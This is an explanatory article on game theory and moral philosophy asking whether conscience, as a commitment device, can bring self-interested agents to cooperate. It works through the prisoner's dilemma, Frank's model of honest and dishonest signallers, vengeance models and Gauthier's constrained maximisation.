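# Conscience as a commitment device: can moral cooperators bring self-interested agents to cooperate?

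## Moral rule-followers and self-interested maximisers in the prisoner's dilemma

People who cooperate usually give something up. A farmer who helps a neighbour with the harvest loses a day's work, and an honest trader forgoes what cheating would have earned. Moral cooperators accept such losses because a rule or a conscience requires it, whether or not they expect to gain. A conscience here means an inner motive, such as guilt, that keeps an agent cooperating when nobody can punish defection. Maximisers take whichever action has the highest expected material payoff for themselves, so they cooperate only when cooperating is that action. Game theorists, evolutionary biologists and moral philosophers have all studied whether moral cooperators can bring maximisers to cooperate too, and how much the moral cooperators lose in the process.

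### The game and its payoffs

Most of this work starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker explained the game to psychologists at Stanford with a story about two prisoners who can each confess or stay silent.

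Four payoffs define the game, and the most common values for them are 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player earns:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
| Player defects | 5 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it earns more whatever the partner does. Two maximisers will both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

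This argument requires only that players know their own payoffs. Their beliefs about the partner's character don't matter, so the result holds however many moral cooperators there are. Let m be the share of unconditional moral cooperators in a population where partners meet at random and everyone else defects. A maximiser who cooperates earns 3m on average, while one who defects earns 5m + 1(1 − m), or 1 + 4m. The advantage of defecting is therefore 1 + m. With these payoffs, it grows with the share of moral cooperators, from 1 when there are none to nearly 2 when almost everyone is one. For other payoffs, the advantage is m(T − R) + (1 − m)(P − S). Both brackets are positive in any prisoner's dilemma, so defecting pays more for every value of m.

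In a simpler version, the donation game, a cooperator gives up a payoff c to give the partner a larger payoff b. Suppose that Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, while Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other, who values it more. In this game the premium on defecting is exactly c, whatever the partner does and however many moral cooperators there are.

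Knowing that the partner will cooperate does not give a maximiser a reason to cooperate either, because defecting would then earn 5, more than cooperating would. This matters for the best-known theory of conscience as an asset. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Frank (1987) modelled how tastes that look irrational, such as those of a person who blushes when lying, can help their owner in situations that require trust. *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004), a reworking of that theory, concludes that emotions can serve as commitment devices in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, R exceeds T, so anyone confident of the partner's cooperation wants to cooperate as well. The dominance argument confirms that conclusion for a single simultaneous dilemma between strangers who must play.

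Some philosophers dispute the argument when the two players are near-copies who reason alike. One player's cooperation is then evidence that the other will cooperate, and on one view of rational choice a player should act on that evidence. Their opponents reply that one player's choice does not cause the other's. Even if the evidential reasoning is sound for near-copies, it gives a maximiser no reason to cooperate with an unconditional moral cooperator, who will cooperate whatever the maximiser does.

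Moral cooperators can influence maximisers only if something else about the situation changes. The players might move in turn, or meet again, so that a player who defects now loses cooperation later. They might also be free to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which either player can opt out for a payoff between P and R, say 2. A player who expects the other to defect then does better by leaving, so defection no longer dominates.

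### Selection among types

Maximisers calculate, whereas in evolutionary game theory each agent belongs to a type with a fixed way of playing. Types that earn more become more common. Biologists developed the theory for animals and treated payoffs as numbers of offspring, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains, the process can also be cultural, with people giving up habits that do badly for habits that do well. Selection here means either process.

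The replicator equation is the usual rule for how each type's share of the population changes between generations. A type's share in the next generation equals its present share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. The share stays the same if the type earns the average, and shrinks in proportion to the shortfall if it earns less.

In a population of half cooperators and half defectors who meet at random, a cooperator meets another cooperator half the time and earns 3, and otherwise earns 0, for an average of 1.5. A defector earns 5 half the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 3. The population averages 2.25. Cooperators' next share is 0.5 × 1.5 / 2.25, or one third. Repeating the calculation gives about 18 per cent and then 6 per cent. Average earnings fall from 2.25 to 1.89 to 1.50, approaching the 1 that everybody earns when all defect. Selection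 can thus make the whole population poorer even though it favours the higher-earning type at each step.

The speed of this decline depends on how much the game contributes to an agent's total payoff. If every agent also earns 10 from the rest of life, the same first step takes cooperators only from 50 to 47 per cent. Cooperators still decline, because defectors earn 1 + m more than they do at every m, the same gap that gives a maximiser a reason to defect. Even a population made up entirely of cooperators is vulnerable, because a few agents who always defect can enter it and spread. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026), a study of reputation and moral rules, sets aside the strategy of always cooperating for this reason.

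This result depends heavily on agents meeting at random. If cooperators met only cooperators, they would earn 3, defectors would earn 1, and cooperation would take over. Biologists use the term "assortment" for the tendency of agents to meet their own kind more often than they would by chance, and several defences of conscience depend on it.

### Three questions about a conscience

A claim that conscience "works" may mean that it changes what other agents do, that it raises its holder's payoff, or that it persists under selection. The last two are easy to confuse, but selection depends on how well a type does relative to its rivals. A conscience that raises its holder's payoff will still lose ground if it raises everyone else's by more.

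*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) gives a model in which conscience can persist without producing cooperation. Some of the population are selfish. The rest are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate if they expect their partner to do the same. Mutual cooperation gives them a satisfaction on top of the material payoff. In the paper's example, this satisfaction is worth 3, which brings their total payoff from mutual cooperation to 6, more than the 5 from defecting against a cooperator. They cooperate if they think their partner is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. But nobody can tell which type their partner is, so when conditional cooperators make up less than half of the population, they all defect out of caution and everyone earns 1. Conscience persists in that state because it does not lower its holder's payoff.

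Ao and Wu then let each player act through one of two kinds of AI agent. One kind can make either move, the other can only cooperate, and the partner can see which kind the player has chosen. If conditional cooperators are 40 per cent of the population, Ao and Wu's formulas imply that 70 per cent of them adopt the AI that can only cooperate. When the other conditional cooperators see that a partner has committed to cooperating in this way, they cooperate too, but selfish players still defect.

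Users of the restricted AI earn an average material payoff of 1.2, slightly more than the 1 that everyone earned without it. Any one of them would have earned 1.56 by not using it while others did, but the satisfaction of mutual cooperation makes up the difference. Selfish players earn the most, at 2.12. Because selection acts only on material payoffs, the share of conditional cooperators falls until it reaches one sixth of the population. At that point, nobody adopts the restricted AI and the decline stops.

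*Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman, 2021) simulated groups whose members could give up some of their own payoff to produce a shared benefit. Anyone caught defecting lost a share of that benefit. Conscience raised cooperation even among the maximisers, because a larger shared benefit gave them more to lose. In one of the paper's two models, however, agents with a conscience became rarer when cooperation was high and more common when it was low.

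### Two senses of "unconditional"

The agents in these models also differ in what their cooperation depends on. "Unconditional" cooperation can mean cooperating regardless of what the partner does, or regardless of how much the agent would gain by defecting.

Odouard and colleagues' agents with a conscience ignore the temptation to defect if a majority of their group cooperated in the previous round. They then cooperate even when nobody is likely to catch them defecting. If the majority defected, they calculate as maximisers do, and cooperate only when the chance of detection multiplied by the share they would lose is at least the cost of cooperating. Ao and Wu's conditional cooperators consider both what others do and how large the temptation is. If mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them, they stop cooperating when the temptation rises from 5 to 7. The restricted AI in the same model considers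 neither, since it has only one possible move. An agent could also consider only the temptation, like a person who will help any stranger, deserving or not, until the cost passes a certain sum.

In game theory, an unconditional cooperator is normally a player who cooperates whatever the partner does. A promise that is unconditional only in the face of temptation is different, because it holds however profitable it would be to break but lapses once the other side has defected. Such a promise can lead a maximiser to cooperate in a way that blanket cooperation cannot, as becomes clear when the players act in turn.

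### Commitment problems

David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on different days and who would each gain from the other's help. The farmer whose corn ripens first would have no reason to return the favour afterwards. His neighbour foresees this and refuses to help, so both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". With the standard payoffs, a second mover who has received cooperation gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so he will defect. The first mover anticipates this and defects too, and each gets 1.

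If the second mover is bound, by conscience or otherwise, to answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, a first mover who knows this earns 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so a maximiser will cooperate. The second mover earns 3 instead of 1 by giving up the chance of 5. A vow to cooperate unconditionally would not have helped, because the first mover would have defected, taking 5 and leaving the second mover with 0. The first mover does not need to be certain about the partner. If a share m of second movers reciprocate and the rest always defect, a first mover earns 3m on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperation is the better choice once m exceeds one third. In the simultaneous game, no value of m was high enough to make cooperation the better choice.

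Hume's farmers face a commitment problem. In such a problem, an agent would gain if others expected them to act a certain way later, but the others can foresee that the action will no longer be in the agent's interest when the time comes. Frank observes that people in this position do better if they can bind themselves now to conduct they will not want to carry out later. The trust game, in which one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return, has the same structure.

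A commitment device is anything that removes or penalises one's own later options and so changes how others act now. Contracts, forfeitable bonds and money held in escrow are external devices. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Evolution and the Capacity for Commitment* points out that other commitments, like a promise of lifelong love, rest on less tangible things such as emotions. A partner can't inspect an inner commitment as they would a contract, so they need some other reason to believe that the motive exists and will hold when the person professing it would profit from abandoning it later.

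Defenders of conscience have offered four main answers. Frank argues that the relevant emotions are visible, so trustworthy people win cooperation from partners who would avoid a calculating person. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that it is rational to become a person who keeps agreements with others of the same kind, and then to keep them even when breaking one would be to your advantage. Theorists of group selection accept that selfish people may outcompete conscientious ones within each group, but argue that conscience spreads because groups with more of it outcompete groups with less. The fourth answer is that the presence of some people who cooperate on principle can affect the agents around them, by changing what is in maximisers' interest when play repeats or by changing what others see and copy.

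## The case that a visible conscience pays

Frank's claim that visible emotions win cooperation for the people who have them builds on a story by the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling imagined a kidnapper who loses his nerve and would like to let his victim go. She promises to keep quiet if he does. *Virtue is a grace*, in Prospect, adds that she will be grateful. But both know that once she is free, she will have no reason to keep her promise. So the kidnapper reluctantly kills her, as Uno (鵜野, 2021) recounts in *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, a Japanese-language review of Frank's 1987 paper.

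Schelling's solution is for the victim to give the kidnapper something he can use to blackmail her. She can confess a past crime to him or, if she has none, commit one in front of him. He could then expose her if she talked, so she has a reason to stay silent and he has a reason to let her go. Fileva, writing about Schelling's theory, points out that his main question was when one person has good reason to believe that another will keep a commitment, rather than whether people should keep their commitments. Anyone who can supply such a reason changes what the other person expects, and so what the other person does.

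Blackmail is rarely an option in ordinary business. Uno describes two firms that would both profit from a joint venture because each has skills or money that the other lacks. Neither can monitor the other's work at a reasonable cost, so neither can punish shirking, and the venture falls through. Frank proposed that guilt could serve the same purpose as the victim's secret. A partner who would feel bad enough about shirking will do the work even if nobody could find out.

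But the other firm must know about the guilt, and a cheat can say "trust me" as easily as an honest person. Frank looked to involuntary signs of emotion, such as changes in posture, voice, face and eyes. One example is the blush. *Saved by the blush* notes, citing Frank's 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, that nobody can blush at will.

### Guilt in a trust game

A trust game shows how guilt can benefit the person who feels it. Suppose Ann can either avoid Ben, in which case each earns 1, or trust him. If she trusts him, Ben can either share, which gives them 2 each, or keep everything, which gives him 3 and her nothing.

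If Ben is a maximiser, Ann stays away, like Hume's farmer who refused to help his neighbour, and each earns 1. Suppose instead that Ben has a conscience, and that the guilt of cheating Ann would feel as bad to him as losing an amount g. Keeping everything is then worth 3 − g to him, so he shares if g is more than 1. If Ann knows this, she trusts him and they earn 2 each. Ann does not need a conscience of her own, because trusting Ben earns her more than staying away. Ben gives up 1 when he shares, but without a conscience he would have earned only 1, because Ann would not have trusted him.

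The argument fails if Ann can't tell who has a conscience. Let m be the share of second players who feel enough guilt to repay trust. Trusting a stranger earns Ann 2m on average and not trusting earns her 1, so she trusts only if m is more than one half. When she does, second players without a conscience earn 3, while those with one earn 2. Selection then makes conscience rarer until m falls to one half. At that point first players no longer gain by trusting strangers, so they stop, and everyone earns 1. If Ann could see who had a conscience, she would trust only those people. They would earn 2 and the others 1, so a conscience would give its owner an advantage over rivals.

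### Anger and threats

Just as guilt makes a promise believable, anger can make a threat believable. In *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Collins (2012) summarises the 1988 book as arguing that guilt restrains people from cheating when a cool calculation favours it, and that anger drives them to punish cheats when a cool calculation shows that punishing isn't worthwhile. The economist Jack Hirshleifer had made a similar case in 1987, describing emotions as guarantors of threats and promises. According to Akdeniz and van Veelen's *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (2021), Hirshleifer suggested that a second mover's preferences could depend on what the first mover had done. The same person might feel generous towards someone who had cooperated and hostile towards someone who had defected. A self-interested first mover who knows this about their partner does best to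 cooperate.

A 1989 review of Frank's book in The New York Review of Books illustrated the logic of anger with nuclear deterrence. Once a country has suffered a first strike, retaliating gains it nothing, so an attacker who expected a purely calculating victim would have nothing to fear. Deterrence works only if the attacker thinks the victim may well retaliate anyway. The review applies the same reasoning to ordinary punishment, which usually costs society more than the offence did and deters only if people expect it to follow anyway. Similarly, a wolf that fights intruders risks serious injury, but Uno notes that it may still do better than one that prefers to retreat, provided that others know its temper.

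*Equilibrium Vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2006) works out when such a temper could survive. In its game, the first player can stay out, which gives both players 0, or trust the second. The second player can then cooperate, which gives each player 1, or defect, which gives the second player 2 and the first player −1. If both players maximise their own payoffs, the second would defect, so the first stays out.

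Friedman and Singh then let the first player take revenge. A betrayed player with vengefulness v spends v on harming the defector. If each unit of harm costs c, the defector loses v/c and ends up with 2 − v/c, which is less than the 1 from cooperating whenever v is greater than c. For example, if each unit of harm costs 0.5 and the first player spends 0.6, the defector loses 1.2 and is left with 0.8. A maximiser who knows this will cooperate, so the first player can trust safely and never has to spend anything on revenge.

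People who mean to cooperate sometimes fail to by mistake, and a vengeful partner will then punish them even at a loss to himself. Mild vengefulness only does its owner harm, because he loses something after every accident and his vengeance is too weak to deter anyone. Friedman and Singh also assumed that people sometimes misjudge how vengeful a partner is. They found two possible long-run outcomes. Either vengeful and unvengeful people coexist and both gain from trust, or only unvengeful people remain and nobody gains anything. A population without vengeance will tend to stay that way, since a slightly vengeful newcomer does worse than everybody else.

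This model is a clear example of an emotion making maximisers cooperate, but it shows little about morality itself. The vengeful players are selfish until someone betrays them, and they follow no moral rule that requires cooperation.

### Frank's model of honest and dishonest types

The formal model in Frank's 1987 paper covers only honesty. In it, people meet only once and cannot punish each other, the conditions least favourable to cooperation. Uno goes through the model step by step.

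Agents are either honest and never cheat in a joint venture, or dishonest and always cheat. Honest agents therefore cooperate unconditionally once a venture has begun, but they can choose their partners beforehand. Let m now be the honest agents' share of the population.

Each pair of agents can enter a full venture, which is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Or they can choose a limited venture in which each can watch the other, so trust is unnecessary. The limited venture gives each agent 1 whatever their types, the same payoff (P) as a full venture between two cheats. Frank chose this value to make things hard for honest agents. A higher value would be plausible and would help them, so if honesty can survive at this value, it can also survive at a higher one. Dishonest agents have no reason to prefer the limited venture, because a full venture never gives them less than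 1.

Every agent also has a signal, a number measuring how trustworthy he or she looks. It depends partly on whether the agent is honest and partly on luck. In the numerical version, honest agents' signals average 3 and dishonest agents' average 2, with a bell-shaped random error of at most 2 in either direction. Honest agents' signals therefore run from 1 to 5, and dishonest agents' from 0 to 4. An agent with a signal above 4 must be honest, one with a signal below 1 must be dishonest, and one in between could be either.

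Observers combine the signal with what they know about the population, using Bayes' rule. If fH(s) and fD(s) measure how common a signal s is among honest and dishonest agents, the probability that someone with that signal is honest is

m·fH(s) / [m·fH(s) + (1 − m)·fD(s)].

A signal of 2.5 is equally common in both types, so the probability that an agent with that signal is honest is m, the honest share of the population. A signal of 3.5 is about four times as common among honest agents. An agent with that signal is honest with a probability of about 63 per cent if 30 per cent of the population is honest, and 90 per cent if 70 per cent is.

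For an honest agent, the venture yields 3 if the partner is honest, which has probability p, and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore 3p, compared with 1 for the safe option, so the agent should enter it only if p is at least one third. Since p rises with the partner's signal, the agent should accept partners whose signals reach a certain cutoff and take the safe option with the rest. The cutoff falls as m rises, because a given signal is more likely to come from an honest person when honest people are more common. It is 2.5 when a third of the population is honest.

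The agents then pair up. Everyone wants a partner with a high signal, so the two agents with the highest signals pair first, then the next two, and so on. In a large population, each agent's partner has almost the same signal as the agent does. Looking honest therefore benefits even a cheat, because it attracts partners who also look honest. The process also produces assortment: honest agents tend to pair with each other because they tend to have higher signals.

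With these signals and payoffs, the two types earn approximately the following:

| Share of honest agents (m) | Cutoff signal | Average for honest agents | Average for dishonest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 4 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 0.41 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Close to 1 | 1 | 3 | 4.6 |

When honest agents are very rare, they accept only partners whose signals no dishonest agent could produce. About 11 per cent of honest agents have such signals. They pair with one another and earn 3, while everybody else earns 1. Honest agents therefore earn slightly more on average, which is enough for honesty to spread.

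Rare dishonest agents have an advantage too. In an almost entirely honest population, people accept nearly anyone. About 89 per cent of dishonest agents clear the cutoff, and almost all of these earn 5 at an honest partner's expense, so dishonesty spreads. As Uno shows, the average payoffs of both types rise with m, but that of the dishonest rises faster, so the two are equal at just one point. Selection brings the population back to that point from either side. With the payoffs used here, the population is then about 41 per cent honest. Everyone earns more than the 1 they would get in a wholly dishonest population, but much less than the 3 in a wholly honest one.

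Frank then added a cost for reading other people's signals. Uno works through this version with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a reading cost of 0.25, and finds that the honest share of the population settles between about 50 and 60 per cent. If more than 87.5 per cent were honest, checking would not be worthwhile, and dishonest agents could join ventures freely. David Friedman gives the same reason in *The Rational Bully* for expecting some dishonesty to persist. If every worker were honest, employers would stop trying to spot liars, and a moderately competent liar could collect both the higher wage paid for honesty and the proceeds of cheating.

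The cost of checking also helps honest agents in one respect. When inspecting a partner has a cost, people demand better odds before doing it, which raises the cutoff. According to Uno, the higher cutoff excludes proportionately more dishonest agents than honest ones, so the honest share ends up higher than if checking were free. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports that Frank also expected people to scrutinize partners more closely when meeting a cheat would do them more harm.

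### Effects on dishonest agents

In Frank's model, a conscience attracts partners for its holder but does not make dishonest agents cooperate. They cheat in every venture they enter, whether honest agents make up 1 per cent of the population or 99 per cent.

Honest agents do make other honest agents more likely to cooperate. When honest agents are rare, about nine in ten of them take the safe option, because they cannot be sure enough that a partner with a signal like their own is honest. At the stable mixture of honest and dishonest agents, about 83 per cent of the honest ones enter full ventures. About 40 per cent of the dishonest ones also enter, in order to cheat. About a third of the population cooperates, all of them honest.

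The trust game had a different outcome because Ann cooperated by trusting, and trusting was in her interest. In Frank's venture, both partners choose at the same time and never meet again, so cheating remains the dominant strategy.

The New York Review of Books suggests that Frank's reasoning gives selfish people a motive for honesty. Buyers look out for used-car dealers who will cheat them, so a dealer wants a reputation for honesty, and if that reputation is hard to get without deserving it, the best way to get it is to be honest. This argument is sensible for dealers who will have other customers, but it doesn't apply to the agents in the model, who meet once and cannot change their type. A maximiser who could choose a type in advance might well prefer to be honest if honest agents were rare, but at the stable mixture both types earn the same average payoff.

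### If cheats could send every signal

The first step in this account, from no honest agents to a few, depends entirely on the signals above 4. Frank assumed that conscience and a reliable sign of it appear together, and that dishonest agents cannot produce some of the signals that honest agents do. He based the second assumption on the fact that imitation takes resources and is often imperfect even in nature, as with the viceroy butterfly, which copies the wing pattern of the poisonous monarch.

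Suppose instead that dishonest agents can produce every signal, but that the most convincing one is ten times as common among honest agents. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone with this signal is honest are 10m to 1 − m. An honest agent needs odds of at least one to two, a probability of one third, so m must be at least 1/21, or about 5 per cent. Below that share, nobody starts a full venture with an honest agent because no signal is convincing enough. Both types then earn 1, so honest agents gain nothing from their honesty and selection does not make them more common.

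When the share of honest agents is just above 5 per cent, they do worse than dishonest ones. If the probability of an honest partner is one third, a venture is worth 1 to an honest agent, no more than the safe option, but 5/3 + 2/3, or about 2.3, to a dishonest agent. Selection would push the honest share back down. A good enough signal might begin to benefit honest agents if they became much more common, but a handful of them could not become common by earning more than their rivals. Friedman and Singh's vengeful players face a similar obstacle, since slight vengefulness brings no advantage either.

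Frank's explanation of how conscience began therefore depends on a more demanding assumption than his explanation of how it could persist. The first requires a sign of conscience that cheats cannot copy at all, while the second may require only a sign that they copy imperfectly.

The economist Joseph Harrington published a comment on the model in 1989, and Frank replied the same year. Later theorists still use its two main elements, which *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) identifies as the power to commit and the ability to recognise others who have committed. In that paper's own model, agents come to recognise each other without an initial visible sign of their type, because they prefer their own kind and can choose partners and stay with them. This could be another route to assortment if bodily signs prove too easy to fake.

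### Revenge and hard bargaining

Akdeniz and van Veelen think that evolutionary research has paid too little attention to Frank, partly because of its focus on the prisoner's dilemma. Most models are about how cooperation can beat defection when both players move at once. The usual answers are that the players meet repeatedly or that the population's structure brings cooperators together. Neither seems to explain why humans cooperate so much more than other primates. Hunter-gatherers are about as closely related to their group members as chimpanzees and gorillas are to theirs, and their interactions are no more repetitive.

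Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that humans differ because they play different games. People make a living by planning ahead and working together, so one person often has to act before knowing what another will do. A commitment that changes the last move can then change the first one too, which it cannot do in a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma that both people have to play.

In these games, a commitment can help its holder by changing how an existing partner behaves or by leading people to choose the holder as a partner. Frank's model concerns only the choice of partners, but both effects are possible in the trust game. If Ben is the only person available, Ann trusts him because of his conscience. If there are several candidates, she picks him for the same reason.

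In the ultimatum game, commitment can benefit one player at the other's expense. One player proposes how to divide 4 euros, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who wants only money will accept 1 euro, so the proposer has no reason to offer more. But if the proposer knows that the responder will angrily reject anything less than 2, the best offer is 2. The responder gains a euro and the proposer loses one, whereas in the trust game both players gain. People who can choose their partners would also prefer to avoid such a responder.

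Some commitments reduce the total payoff. Akdeniz and van Veelen give the example of a mafia boss who destroys businesses that don't pay enough protection money. Destroying a business brings in nothing, but the others keep paying because they expect him to do it. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that a theory of commitment predicts vengefulness as well as honesty. In Frank's earlier, milder version of the point, as Uno explains it, people who walk away from profitable deals they consider unfair lose money at the time but become known as tough bargainers and get better terms later.

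Akdeniz and van Veelen also use commitment to explain why people care so much about sincerity. In what they call the insurance game, each of two friends may be lucky and get 3 or unlucky and get 0. If only one is lucky, that friend can help the other, which leaves both with 2. Helping leaves the lucky friend 1 worse off at that moment. But if each is lucky half the time, independently of the other, friends who always help average 1.75, compared with 1.5 for those who never do. People therefore benefit from finding a friend who really cares, and from being able to recognise one who only pretends to.

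Experiments provide some support for this account. In one that Akdeniz and van Veelen describe, responders rejected low offers less often when a computer had generated them than when a person had. In another, responders rejected an unequal offer less often if the proposer's only alternative had been even more unequal. A dislike of inequality alone would not produce these differences, but anger that serves to influence proposers might. Second players in trust games also returned more when the first player had chosen to send them money than when the experimenters had supplied the same amount.

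Another experiment tested promises and threats. The first player could keep 60 kronor or invest them, which turned them into 100. The second player then proposed a division of the 100, which the first could accept or reject. Investment increased when first players could threaten in advance to reject low offers. It increased even more when second players could make promises, which they kept. This fits Frank's suggestion that making a promise can activate a commitment.

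These results show that people have the emotions the theory requires, but not that those emotions evolved because visible commitments benefited the people who made them. Akdeniz and van Veelen deliberately leave aside how a commitment could be credible, and infer from people's behaviour that credible commitments must have evolved somehow. A rival explanation is that people carry over habits from everyday life, where most dealings are repeated and both fairness and revenge can serve self-interest. Akdeniz and van Veelen reply that people in experiments adjust quite accurately to the probability of meeting again, so they are unlikely to be confused about whether they will. But they accept that fakers would undermine any signal of commitment as faking became more common. They expect a permanent struggle between people with real commitments, people who pretend to have them, and people trying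 to tell the two apart.

Even a real and visible commitment can sometimes be disastrous for its holder. The New York Review of Books describes three television technicians who tried to save a woman from a gunman in a Manhattan parking lot in 1982. He shot all three dead. Frank's argument is consistent with such cases because it requires only that a disposition benefits its holder on average. But the average has to include these cases, and the benefits have to come from people who notice the disposition and respond to it, so a rescuer who dies among strangers gets none of them.

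The review also criticizes Frank for being unclear about what counts as rational. Sometimes he accepts the economist's view that rational people calculate their own advantage, which makes keeping a costly promise irrational. At other times he says it is rational to have feelings that will override calculation. Akdeniz and van Veelen accept the tension and call such behaviour "rationally irrational". On their account, Ben is better off being someone who shares, but once he has the money, sharing it is still a mistake in terms of his material interests. Gauthier denied that sharing was a mistake.

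## The case that it is rational to become someone who keeps agreements

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that Ben acts rationally when he shares the money, even if keeping it would earn him more and Ann could do nothing about it. Gauthier started from the economist's view that rational people maximise their own expected utility, and concluded that such people would become the sort who keep agreements. His argument does not appeal to guilt or any other feeling.

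In *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, Mintoff (1993) divides Gauthier's argument into two parts. Gauthier first works out what morality requires by asking what rational bargainers would agree to. He then argues that people who know enough about one another have reason to comply. In the prisoner's dilemma, the obvious bargain is for both players to cooperate, so the only question is whether they have reason to comply.

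### Two ways of choosing

Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always picks the act that is best for him, so he keeps an agreement only when keeping it benefits him more than breaking it. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with people she expects to keep them too.

Straightforward and constrained maximisers compare different payoffs. Suppose a player thinks there is a chance x that the partner will cooperate. With the standard payoffs, cooperating is worth 3x and defecting is worth 1 + 4x. A straightforward maximiser compares these and always defects. A constrained maximiser compares 3x with 1, the payoff if nobody cooperates, and cooperates if x is more than one third. If x is lower, she defects, so she is a conditional cooperator. Frank's honest agents use the same threshold when they decide whether to enter a venture.

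McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, notes that in a repeated game straightforward and constrained maximisers might both cooperate as long as their partner did, because defecting would make them lose later cooperation. In the last round there is no later cooperation to lose, so a straightforward maximiser defects, while a constrained maximiser still cooperates with another constrained maximiser.

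Mintoff points out a gap in this definition. If two constrained maximisers meet, each will cooperate if she expects the other to, but the definition gives neither of them a basis for that expectation. Defining a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximisers would be circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested a solution based on the version of the game in which players move in turn. He defines a constrained maximiser as someone who would return cooperation if she moved second, and who cooperates in the simultaneous game with anyone else who would return it. A straightforward maximiser does not meet this definition because, like Hume's second farmer, she would not return cooperation.

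### When the disposition pays

Gauthier asks which disposition a rational person would choose if people could choose one. He first assumes that dispositions are transparent, so that nobody mistakes one kind of person for the other. Let m be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. A constrained maximiser gets 3 with her own kind and 1 with everyone else, an average of 1 + 2m. A straightforward maximiser always gets 1, because nobody cooperates with him. The constrained maximiser therefore does better whenever there are others of her kind to meet. McClennen explains that she gains because other people give her opportunities they would not give a straightforward maximiser.

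Real people are harder to read, so Gauthier replaced transparency with "translucency", the assumption that others can tell a person's disposition more accurately than by guessing, though not perfectly. Koons (1994) explains that this matters to the argument because someone who really is a constrained maximiser is more likely to pass for one.

Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a straightforward maximiser who meets a constrained one manages to exploit her. All other meetings end in mutual defection, which earns each player P. Compared with earning P every time:

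- a constrained maximiser gains R − P in a share mp of her meetings and loses P − S in a share (1 − m)q;
- a straightforward maximiser gains T − P in a share mq of his meetings.

Constraint therefore pays if

m p (R − P) > (1 − m) q (P − S) + m q (T − P).

With the standard payoffs, this becomes 2mp > (1 − m)q + 4mq. Dividing by 2mq gives

p/q > 3/2 + 1/(2m).

If half the population is constrained, p must be more than 2.5 times q. Even if almost everyone is constrained, p must be at least about twice q. As m approaches zero, the required ratio grows without limit because 1/(2m) does. If people could only guess, p and q would be equal and constraint would never be the better choice.

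The following table shows average earnings when p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, assuming that constrained maximisers cooperate with everyone they take to be like themselves:

| Share of constrained maximisers (m) | Ratio p/q must exceed | Constrained maximiser earns | Straightforward maximiser earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51.5 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.70 | 1.40 |
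| 0.9 | 2.06 | 2.42 | 1.72 |

In this example, constrained agents do better than unconstrained ones once they make up more than a fifth of the population, and their advantage grows as their share rises. Frank's honest agents did best relative to cheats when honest agents were rare. They became less careful as honesty spread, whereas Gauthier's condition holds p and q fixed.

The condition above leaves out cases where one constrained maximiser recognises another but is not recognised in return, so she cooperates and the other defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation to the model. With the standard payoffs, it does constrained maximisers no harm on average. One of the pair gets 5 and the other 0, an average of 2.5, whereas the condition treats the meeting as mutual defection and gives them 1 each.

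### Who goes first

Gauthier accepted that people would not benefit from being constrained in a world of straightforward maximisers. Sugden writes in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that Gauthier supported his claim that they do benefit in the actual world with informal judgements about how translucent people are and how many are already constrained. Sugden reads him as also claiming that each person gains more from being constrained the more others are, and that everyone is better off if everyone is constrained. The first claim holds in the model if p is more than 1.5 times q. The second follows from the payoffs, provided that constrained maximisers usually recognise one another.

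Gauthier lets a player who is choosing a disposition treat everyone else's disposition as fixed. Mintoff finds this inconsistent, because Gauthier also insists that rational players of the dilemma must treat each other's choices as responses to their own expected choices. Franssen concludes that Gauthier's argument applies only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers who are not rational actors themselves.

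This is a serious problem for a theory about what all rational people would do. But a lone maximiser among people who follow moral rules is in the position Franssen describes. If enough of them keep agreements with others who do the same, he has a selfish reason to become like them. In the example above, such people would have to make up more than a fifth of the population.

The argument does not explain how people who keep agreements come to make up a fifth of the population. Below that share they earn less than straightforward maximisers, so they must keep agreements for some reason other than gain. Gauthier's constrained maximisers have no such reason. When they make up less than a ninth of the population, cooperating with people who look trustworthy earns them less than the payoff of 1 they would get if nobody cooperated, and by definition they then stop cooperating.

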